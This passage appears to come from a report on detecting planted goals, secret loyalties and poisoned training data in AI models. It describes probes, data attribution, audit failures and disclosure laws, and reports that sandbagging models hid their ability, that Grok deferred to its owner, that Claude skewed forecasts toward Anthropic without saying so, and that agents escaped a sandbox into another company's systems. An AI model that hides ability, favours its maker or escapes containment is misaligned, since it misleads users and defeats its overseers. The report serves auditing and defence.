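The audit worked because each saboteur sometimes did something that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like ordinary error to be much harder to catch, because an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. They had not seen their automated auditors make such comparisons well. A slight preference for Halden's gloves also shows up only in an average.

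### Probes

A linear probe is one of the simplest white-box tools. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h$$

A high score s suggests that the property the probe tests for is present. Researchers find the weights w by comparing the model's activity in cases with and without the property.

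MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the *Sleeper Agents* models in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They derived the weights from contrasting answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they needed no examples of the planted behaviour. Given one prompt on which the model was about to misbehave and one on which it wasn't, the best probes gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time.

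But a probe of this kind responds to what the model is doing at that moment. If the cue never comes up in an audit, the probe has no misbehaviour to detect, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave auditors five models. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning that they hid some of their ability in tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly, still worse than expected from random guessing. Probes flagged one of the sandbagging models but also raised false alarms about harmless ones, and the auditors couldn't tell which results to trust.

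Training on a single correct demonstration of a task did restore the sandbagging models' full performance on it, although it sometimes improved the benign models too. The method requires a task with a correct answer, and the question of which brand of gloves a hospital should buy doesn't have one.

Across *AuditBench*, white-box tools had mixed results. On models trained on documents and then given the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This was partly because the agent often chased false leads or failed to understand useful clues. One of the stronger tools was a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), this tool beat other interpretability methods at extracting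 secrets that models had learned to keep.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A reviewer who also has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both copies on 10,000 pieces of random web text and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

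$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here j is the position of the token and N is the number of texts x. The average difference contained information about the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the team translated the difference into words, many of the words were related to the subject of the fine-tuning data. When they amplified the difference and added it to the tuned model's activity, the model wrote text resembling that data.

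They tested the method on 33 models with deliberately planted traits or beliefs. An AI agent with these results and five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, using up to 50 prompts. For finer details, the success rates were 30% with the results and 1% without them.

One of the 33 was a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The agent worked this out without asking the model any questions, so in this case the model was a much better source of evidence than its unreadable training data.

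However, the traces seem to be specific to narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues think they are a form of overfitting: when every example has the same subject, the model starts to treat that subject as always relevant. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, and broad training for conversation left few or no traces. Commercial fine-tuning usually covers many subjects, so a reviewer shouldn't expect to match the 91% result on a finished product.

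For Halden's assistant, the method might well reveal that the fine-tuning concerned medical supplies. But the reviewer would already know that from the declaration, and detecting the subject wouldn't necessarily show which way the reviews were biased.

### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

Training data attribution, which researchers also tried as a filter for subliminal learning, works back from something the model does to the training examples behind it. The most direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but that would take one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

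$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here θ is the finished weights, f measures the behaviour (for example, the probability of recommending Halden's gloves), and L is the loss on the training example z. Each ∇ term gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the quantity after it. H describes how the loss curves around the finished weights. A large positive I(z) means counting the example more heavily in training would have strengthened the behaviour.

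The method takes a lot of computing for two reasons. H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would contain about 49 billion billion numbers, and researchers have to approximate it. The method also needs a gradient for every example it scores, which takes about as much computing as training on that example once. Scoring 10,000 reviews takes little computing, but scoring a whole pretraining set takes roughly as much as another pass of training.

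In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a faster approximation of the Hessian, H. To reduce computation, they also tried scoring only documents that shared words with the text they were investigating. This method can't find documents that are connected to a behaviour but share no words with that text, such as the number sequences. They also found that a document's estimated influence dropped to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the reverse of their order in the text, so a low score doesn't prove that a document is irrelevant.

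Attribution varies in accuracy from case to case, and it was only partly reliable as a filter for subliminal learning. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, a fault nobody had planted. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data responsible.

In a more serious case, Anthropic searched its own training for the origin of some of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning after a cybersecurity incident involving the model. It could not identify a single root cause, even though it had far more access than any outside reviewer is likely to get.

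Attribution also requires a known behaviour to trace. Someone who had already noticed that Halden's assistant favoured the company's gloves could use attribution to confirm that the preference came from the reviews. The scores would not show whether the company had chosen those reviews unfairly, because a fair selection would also influence what the model says about gloves.

### Screening the data

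Examiners can check a dataset before anyone trains on it without knowing the behaviour in advance. But in a February 2026 stress test, Draganov and colleagues found that poisoned data could keep its harmful effect despite checks on the data. In a second stress test, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported that training data could pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

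A clean screen is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is harmless, though a hit, as in the loyalty experiment, is much stronger evidence of harm. Screening still catches careless builders, and it costs little compared with training.

### Laboratory models and a well-resourced builder

Researchers planted all the behaviours in these audits in order to study them, mostly by giving an existing model a modest amount of extra training. That probably makes the behaviours easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about *AuditBench*, citing the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds them will also find behaviours that arose naturally.

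Failed audits are better evidence of what a determined builder could hide than successful ones are. If a small research team could hide a behaviour from competent auditors, a company with more staff and computing power presumably could too. Such a company might also be able to hide a behaviour that auditors found in the small team's model. VentureBeat quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calling the hidden-objective model a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project". Marks thought it would be hard to repeat without deep access to the training process, which a builder would have but outsiders would not.

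The successes also rest on very few models. Catching three saboteurs out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, because an audit with that rate would still catch all three about 5% of the time:

$$0.37^3 \approx 0.05$$

Even this calculation assumes that future saboteurs resemble those three. A professional audit has already missed real misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents.

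Laboratory models are still the only cases where researchers know the right answer, so they are the best way to compare tools and find out which kinds of access matter. None of these audits ran the experiment closest to Halden's case, which would give blind auditors a complete, attested dataset from a builder who had chosen every document expecting them to read it. The hidden-objective game came closest, but its auditors had only samples, and its documents openly described the flaws the model had learned to exploit.

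## Deployed systems and what builders disclose about their data

There is no public case of a builder hiding goal-biasing content in training data that it had declared. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because establishing a case would require the complete dataset behind a commercial model, and the companies that sell the leading models don't release theirs. The closest observations are of finished products that deferred to their owner or favoured their maker.

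### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this on the first attempt. He asked which side the model supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok 4 searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user got "Palestine" after the model searched for its own earlier statements instead.

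When Willison had the model print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither mentioned Musk, so he found no evidence there for the simplest explanation, an instruction from xAI. The system prompt did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner. His second test fits this. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, the model ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

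xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. According to the company, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. Two days earlier, The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) had reported xAI's statement that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

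*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the episode to argue that the danger is real, and says the model consulted one person's views "systematically". "Systematically" is a strong word for Willison's evidence, which was three examples, including his own, and one counterexample. Still, the episode shows that a commercial model can give one person's views special weight without any visible instruction to do so.

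The promised fix suggests that Grok's tendency to defer to Musk lay at least partly in the weights and therefore came from training. That doesn't show a secret loyalty, which somebody has to instil on purpose, because training could have produced the tendency in many ways. Ordinary news articles state that Musk owns xAI, and a model could have worked out the rest. Fine-tuning examples or reinforcement learning scores could also have encouraged deference to him, by accident or otherwise. xAI has an obvious interest in the innocent explanation, although Willison had reached it independently. Grok also showed its searches to the user, which would be an odd way to carry out a secret aim.

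With a complete declared dataset, a reviewer could have searched the fine-tuning data for examples in which the model adopts Musk's views. Finding none would have made the innocent explanation more likely, though it wouldn't have ruled out the reinforcement learning as the cause.

### Claude and investments in Anthropic

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for a less visible kind of favouritism in models that nobody had built as test cases. In their best-known test, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop in the next five years. The researchers compared the answers for six different companies. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.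 Qureshi (2026), who interviewed the study's senior researcher, Owain Evans, describes the result as a subtle failure in an off-the-shelf model.

No single answer reveals the bias, because a wide range of forecasts is reasonable. The researchers therefore estimate what share of answers the company's name must have shifted:

$$p_{\text{biased}} = \frac{p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}}{1 - p_{\text{other}}}$$

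Here p_own and p_other are the shares of answers that are more favourable than the median answer for companies other than the model's maker. The user names the maker for p_own and another company for p_other, so p_other is about one half. If 70% of the answers about Anthropic were more favourable than that median, the estimate would be 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

One objection is that a user who names a company may really be asking about that company's prospects. This largely explains Gemini's results, since its reasoning sometimes covered Google's particular strengths and risks. It explains Claude's results less well, and a second test weakens the objection. In that test, the user quoted a tweet by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, that tagged one AI company. The user then asked how likely it was that *any* company would reach artificial general intelligence with such models. Claude Opus 4.7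 and 4.8 gave more optimistic answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

In a third test, the user asked for research relevant to leaving an interesting job for a duller, better-paid one. Claude models presented the research as more favourable to moving when the user would be joining Anthropic than when they would be leaving it.

The models seldom disclosed any of this. In the investment test, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the conflict had affected the estimate. In the tweet test, the reasoning usually didn't mention a conflict.

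But the study gives no direct evidence about the cause, because Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the answers of finished products and couldn't trace the favouritism to particular training documents. They discuss one possible source that is public, Claude's constitution, which describes Anthropic's mission and calls Claude central to the company's commercial success. It also tells Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people, so they consider the bias unlikely to be intentional. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating revenue as a goal in itself, which would fit its models' neutral results, though those models may also simply place less value on OpenAI.

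If the constitution is responsible, then openly published training material biased a model in a way that its writers explicitly disclaimed. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without the relevant passages, and nobody has published such an experiment. The comparison between companies needs some caution because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, and they say that many of the biases were small.

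A reviewer can use the method without any training data. Someone testing Halden's assistant could describe two brands of gloves, ask which one a hospital should buy, and repeat the question many times with the makers' names swapped. A consistent shift towards whichever gloves carried Halden's name would be good evidence of favouritism. The test would miss a preference for some feature that only Halden's gloves have.

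### An outsider's text in a commercial model

According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and in 2025 this text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek hasn't released R1's training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the text was in it or that it caused the behaviour.

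If the account is right, one person changed a major commercial model through public text, without the developer's cooperation. The change weakened a safeguard rather than giving the model a goal, but it still matters for interpreting a declared dataset. A reviewer who found goal-biasing text among billions of web pages could not conclude that the builder had put it there, because the builder might have collected it without noticing. Accidental inclusion would be a much less convincing explanation for 10,000 reviews that a company's own staff had picked.

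### The European Union's public summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of their training content. Companies have had to do this for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do it for models that were already on the market. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

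The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form for these summaries. The template covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, with more detail for some kinds of data than others.

| Data | What the company has to publish |
|---|---|
| All text combined | One of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
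| Public datasets | The name of each large one (over 3% of the public data of its type), and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the company collected | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
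| Synthetic data | The name of the model that wrote it, or information about that model if it is not on the market |

The middle size band is wide enough to hold every training set in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The template does not require providers to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". In Halden's case, a reviewer would need this information most. A summary might cover Halden's 10,000 reviews with a single phrase about customer feedback.

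Halden might not have to publish anything. A company that modifies someone else's model has to publish a summary only if the change is large enough to make the company the provider of a new model, and the summary has to cover only the data the company added.

The template's entry on synthetic data is the most useful for detecting inherited traits, because subliminal learning depends heavily on which model wrote the data. The Commission included it partly so that people could see when one model had learned from another. The rest of the template mainly serves copyright holders and people whose personal data a company may have used.

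### How companies complied in 2026

Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, open-source developers were ahead, and summaries for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models were still missing, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, searches for companies' public summaries of their training data and grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, in the week after enforcement began, most of the graded summaries had a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No company had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domain names. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its many dated versions they had used,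 so nobody could look up the pages. Answers about synthetic data were often vague too.

By early December, AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries and 46 models that AIAL believed should have had one but didn't. Pressure from regulators may have encouraged developers to publish. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they were complying with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

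Although there were more summaries, those from the leading companies were not much more detailed. AIAL gave a D+ for usefulness to all six OpenAI summaries and all eight Anthropic summaries it had graded. One summary from Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ on both measures.

Complete answers can still give a reviewer very little information. Maynard compared answers to the template's yes-or-no questions about six kinds of source. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six. The Swiss AI Initiative answered yes only to public datasets for its Apertus model, which gives a reviewer a much better idea of where to look.

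### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, and they can give the number of data points in general ranges. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the law seems to reach beyond the large AI companies and may cover businesses that materially modify someone else's model. The law is therefore more likely than the EU rule to apply to Halden.

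AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose how their datasets further the system's intended purpose, and whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. These requirements come closer to covering Halden's selection than anything in the EU template. But Halden could truthfully answer that detailed product reviews help its assistant recommend supplies. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly, stayed close to the law's wording, and left out details of particular datasets.

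Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that dataset transparency laws won't make companies accountable as long as the practices and rationales behind their datasets stay hidden. Halden's case supports this, because a longer list of sources would not help a reviewer much without the staff's reasons for choosing 5% of the reviews.

### Fully open datasets

A few developers publish the data itself. The best-known example is OLMo, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Anyone can download and search Dolma, the dataset of about three trillion tokens used to pretrain the first OLMo models. The institute also publishes the training code and checkpoints from throughout training.

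Reading a sample would still be a poor way to find a few planted documents in a dataset this large. Publishing the data lets anyone scan the whole set by computer, as often as they like, and test suspicions that nobody had when it came out.

The institute also released the tools it used to filter Dolma. Much of the raw material came from Common Crawl, which is also public, so an outsider can in principle compare the web pages the institute kept with the ones it discarded. Halden's declaration does not allow this comparison, because the other 190,000 reviews are missing. To allow it, a commercial builder with a private pool of data would have to release the pool or let a reviewer inspect it.

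### What attestation would need instead

Attestation needs a declaration at the level of individual documents, because it works by linking exact data to exact weights.

| Disclosure | Individual documents | Amount of data | How the builder chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | No | Broad bands | A general approach, where a company used only part of a large public dataset |
| AB 2013 | No | General ranges | The purpose of any cleaning or other changes |
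| Published OLMo data | Yes | Exact | Filtering tools |
| Declaration for attestation | Yes, to the last character | Exact | Not required |

A public summary is too vague to serve as such a declaration, because many different datasets would fit the same summary and produce different models. Northgate could leave its thousand memos out of a summary without changing the size band or any list of websites. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data.

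The OLMo releases come much closer, since they include most of what Choi and colleagues' protocol needs. But a developer has to build the protocol's hashed seed into a training run from the start. Without that seed, an outsider could still retrain short stretches between published checkpoints and compare the resulting weights with the published ones.

The AI Act requires providers to document more about how they selected their data than they have to publish. Under Annex XI, their technical documentation must cover how they obtained and selected the data, including any methods they used to detect bias. The AI Office can request this documentation, but the public can't.

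## Threat analyses and proposed checks beyond a list of data

Records of how a company selected its data, like those the AI Office can request, provide evidence that a list of documents leaves out. Three analyses from 2026 discuss what else should help against planted goals, but they are arguments and report no measurements of their own.

### Three views of how much records help

In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson sorts companies' possible defences into three plans. Under Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything it trains on, audits the finished model with black-box and white-box methods, and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. Plan B omits the record of the data. Plan C also omits the protection against swapping, and Davidson suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C. He thinks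 defenders have "a strong advantage" under Plan A, and he expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually.

The record matters in Davidson's argument because it stops an attacker from adding untracked data. The company can then filter the data before training, or save it to guide audits afterwards. But the strong advantage is a prediction. Davidson calls his piece a rough research note, and most of it proposes contests between attackers and defenders to test such claims.

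Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that inspecting content is not enough, because harmless-looking examples can pass on traits. They think other defences have gaps too, since a model may recognise that it is being tested, white-box tools may not distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about that person, and the system that monitors a model in use may be compromised. They are still fairly hopeful, because a secret loyalty always has a principal, which gives defenders something specific to test for.

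Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences: auditing the training data, securing the infrastructure, auditing the model, and AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. They call all four "significantly underdeveloped" and want investment in them at the same time. They especially favour combining white-box methods with audits of the training data.

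Davidson disagrees with Kwon and colleagues less than it appears. The advantage Davidson describes comes from combining a record with audits, while Kwon and colleagues object to relying on inspection alone. Davidson also lists as an open question whether harmless-looking data could instil sophisticated malicious behaviour. The remaining dispute is over how much a complete record helps when nothing in it looks wrong. In the auditing game, auditors did much better with the data, which supports Davidson, but the game's documents described the model's flaws openly. The number sequences in subliminal learning support Kwon and colleagues.

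Davidson wrote in January that the black-box audits of the time could "probably" catch a secret loyalty. That judgement has since been partly tested. By May, the audits in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* had found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. But that loyalty was narrow. Davidson may still be right about a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, which is one of the three attacks that most concern him, because it would give auditors more chances to notice.

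But Davidson expected audits to get worse because models would become better at hiding secrets, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters is not very good at that. The audits failed because nobody had asked about the right person, a problem that already exists and doesn't depend on models becoming more deceptive. Reading the data, however, did expose the planted conversations in the same experiment, which supports his preference for Plan A over Plan B.

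### When the builder is the suspect

Davidson considers attackers such as foreign governments, company employees, and misaligned AI systems, and treats the company as the defender that carries out every measure in Plan A. Banerjee and Aarne likewise define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, but Halden authorised its own choice of reviews.

These writers also consider the threat from a company's own leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), an earlier report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, treats AI systems loyal to the heads of institutions as a separate risk from secret loyalties. In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee says he is most concerned about company leadership and state actors. Senior executives have access to the training infrastructure and can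 bypass security and monitoring. But most of the proposed measures depend on the company to run them.

The defender loses much of their advantage when the builder plants the data. Documents planted by an intruder have a different history from the rest because somebody added them at an odd time, from an odd account, or without approval, and a good record shows this even if the text looks innocent. If the builder planted them, a reviewer still learns exactly what went into the model, which is valuable, but every document has the same respectable history, so the reviewer can't look for the ones that don't belong.

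Davidson suggests that companies limit who knows how their filters and audits work, so that an attacker can't practise against them. But a builder knows its own filters, so an outside auditor would need tests that the builder hasn't seen. The auditor should also choose those tests after the builder has committed to its finished weights, as Liang and colleagues' proof of test scores requires.

Finally, customers need evidence that the model they use is the one the auditor examined. Banerjee and Aarne propose that companies prove to users which model version and system prompt they are using. Without such proof, Halden could pass an audit and then tell its assistant, in a system prompt, to recommend Halden's gloves.

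### Records of which model wrote the synthetic data

Banerjee and Aarne want every synthetic example to include a record of the model that wrote it, mainly because of subliminal learning. They also want developers to record the address and date of each web page, and to keep some auditable record of who has handled data from suppliers.

If reviewers know which model wrote the data, they can check whether that teacher shares a base model with the student, the condition under which traits pass most strongly. They can then test the teacher, which may be much easier than finding a signal in its output. The record also takes little storage. A 32-byte fingerprint of the author model for each of a billion examples takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

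A useful record has to include the model's name, the instructions it received, and any selection among its answers. In the original owl experiment, the teacher's preference came only from its system prompt, so a record of the model's name alone would have been the same for biased and unbiased numbers. The record should also cover the training history of the teacher and of the models that taught it, which an outside supplier may refuse to disclose.

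Somebody also has to check that the labels are true. A company that keeps its own records can label an example however it likes, unless the system that generated the text signed it when generating it. None of this helps with Halden's reviews, because people wrote them.

### Logs of selection and filtering

A log of how the builder chose its data comes closest to supplying what a reviewer of Halden lacks. Banerjee and Aarne propose recording every change, filter and transformation that a company applies to its data. They intend the log to help investigators after an incident, but a reviewer could also use it before a product goes on sale.

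Suppose Halden had published a fingerprint of all 200,000 reviews before its staff began choosing, and had kept the 190,000 they rejected. An auditor with access to the whole pool could then estimate what share of it favoured Halden's products, without having to be told. If the true shares were 60% in the pool and 65% among the chosen reviews, reading about 1,470 from each would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This would take one person a few weeks, or much less time if an AI model sorted the reviews.

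For fine-tuning data, storage is hardly an obstacle. At 200 words each, all 200,000 reviews take up about 240 megabytes. Pretraining is harder, because a developer may discard far more text than it keeps, and may have to delete some of it for legal reasons.

Records of the training run itself are even larger. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights, gradients and other details at every training step, and warn of major storage bottlenecks. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one snapshot takes 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone for 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. A builder can log its filters and the documents they removed without keeping these records.

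But a log records the rule, not the motive for it. If it shows that Halden dropped every product review under fifty words, the reviewer can rerun the rule and measure its effect, but still won't know whether anyone chose fifty because of that effect. Logging the rules that staff tried and abandoned would help. If the log showed that a builder had tested eleven cut-offs and kept the one most favourable to its own gloves, it would be hard for the builder to claim that the effect was a coincidence.

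Banerjee and Aarne also suggest canary testing, in which a company plants known bad examples and checks that its filters catch them. A reviewer could plant such examples in a copy of the declared data and measure what fraction a human or AI reader recognises. The result would apply only to the kind of document the reviewer planted.

### Approval by several people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to a dataset or filter and any release of a new model. For releases, they also want a log of who approved the model, what tests it passed and how the company intended it to behave.

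Approval increases the number of people who would have to take part in a deception and helps investigators identify whom to question, but it gives a reviewer no direct information about the data. The statement of intended behaviour may be more useful, because a reviewer can test the AI against it. If Halden had stated that its assistant should treat all suppliers alike, a measured preference for Halden's own gloves would contradict a written commitment.

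Requiring approval causes delay, and the paper acknowledges that measures like this impose a "productivity tax" that discourages companies from adopting them. The larger weakness is that all the approvers may work for the same employer. Four signatures from Halden's marketing department are not much better than one. Approval would be a much stronger check if one signatory worked for somebody else.

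Even internal approval may deter people, though. Banerjee argues in his essay that defenders only have to make a secret loyalty difficult enough to install, and the consequences of discovery severe enough, that a rational person wouldn't try. Named approvals help with the consequences, provided that somebody outside the company can impose them.

### Swapping one principal for another

A principal-swap test puts the same situation to a model many times and changes only who stands to benefit. Kwon and colleagues want developers to include such tests in their safety audits, with a list of likely principals and matched controls. Let r(A) be how often the model favours the suspect A, and r(B) how often it favours comparable others. Because ordinary models also favour some names over others, the auditor should subtract the same difference in a clean comparison model, whose rates carry a zero:

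$$D = \left[r(A) - r(B)\right] - \left[r_0(A) - r_0(B)\right]$$

A clearly positive D means the model under review favours A more than an ordinary model does. It doesn't prove that anyone intended this, as the tests on Claude and investments in Anthropic illustrate.

The test becomes less practical as the number of suspects grows. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the leading companies. He considers both numbers manageable. But Lamerton and Roger say that searching every combination of principal and activating condition would take too much computation, even for a moderately broad list.

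A rough calculation helps to decide between them. It uses the rates from Lamerton and Roger's swap test, 18% for the right politician and about 6% for others. The other inputs are 20 possible conditions, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across the whole search.

| Principals | Combinations to test | Attempts per combination | Total attempts |
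|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | About 320 | 160,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | About 410 | 4.1 million |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | About 460 | 18 million |

If each attempt costs two cents, including grading by an AI model, the shortest search costs about $3,200 and the longest about $370,000. A frontier company or a government could afford either. Lamerton and Roger were considering long automated conversations, which cost far more than single questions, so Banerjee seems closer to right about the list of principals.

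The main difficulty is listing the conditions. The figure of twenty is an assumption, and nobody has counted the circumstances in which a loyalty might activate. In the experiment, swapping in four other politicians separated the right one on three of four scores when the automated auditor Petri was given both the name and the condition, but showed no meaningful difference when it was given only the name.

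Banerjee's list is also designed for attempts to seize power, so it wouldn't include a manufacturer of surgical gloves. For commercial loyalties, the obvious first step would be to have the builder declare its financial interests, which may also take the least effort of all the changes discussed here. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief on AI agents, notes that no requirement or standard mechanism exists for disclosing developers' conflicts of interest. If Halden had to state that it owns a glove maker, an auditor would know both the principal and the subject and would have only one combination to search.

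Banerjee also suggests comparing models from several companies by giving them the same task and looking for disagreements, since one actor is unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in all of them. A hospital could ask a rival's assistant about gloves, but the rival may also sell gloves, and its assistant may favor them.

### Auditors with the data and the weights

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, says that these audits should rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much such access adds. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of a model's internals it could access, and how many queries it could make.

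How much access to a model's internals helped an auditor depended on the task. Asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than access did in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different input, because faking many layers of internal activity is harder than changing one output. In detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, most of the benefit of access came from seeing the last hidden layer. More access made detection worse for some kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on.

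Halden's bias is most like the difference between two groups, so if the company is honest, an auditor might need only to ask its assistant many questions. If Halden might tamper with the answers, the auditor would want access to the model's weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues didn't test either kind of access, so their results don't show how much it would add. The auditing game remains better evidence on that point.

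Recent practice falls well short of these proposals. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

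In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a coalition called the AI Evaluator Forum then set conditions. The forum said evaluators should have the same systems, data and tools as the company's own assessors, access to the company's board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation. If companies agreed, an evaluator could in principle see both the training data and the record of how staff chose it.

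An Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Halden is not a frontier developer, so the law wouldn't apply to it.

An auditor also has to be independent of the suspected principals, and companies currently choose who evaluates them. Government auditors don't fully solve this, since Banerjee's list includes officials of the United States and its allies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at a federal AI centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had to report informally to a White House office. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some private evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism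 movement. Several auditors with different funders would be more convincing than any one of them.

### Confidentiality, expense and false alarms

Companies object to wider access mainly because it could expose trade secrets. Their data selection methods are among the secrets they most want to protect, and the EU's template for public summaries was deliberately written so that they don't have to describe them precisely. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought considerable control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), although both companies' leaders had promised evaluators editorial independence.

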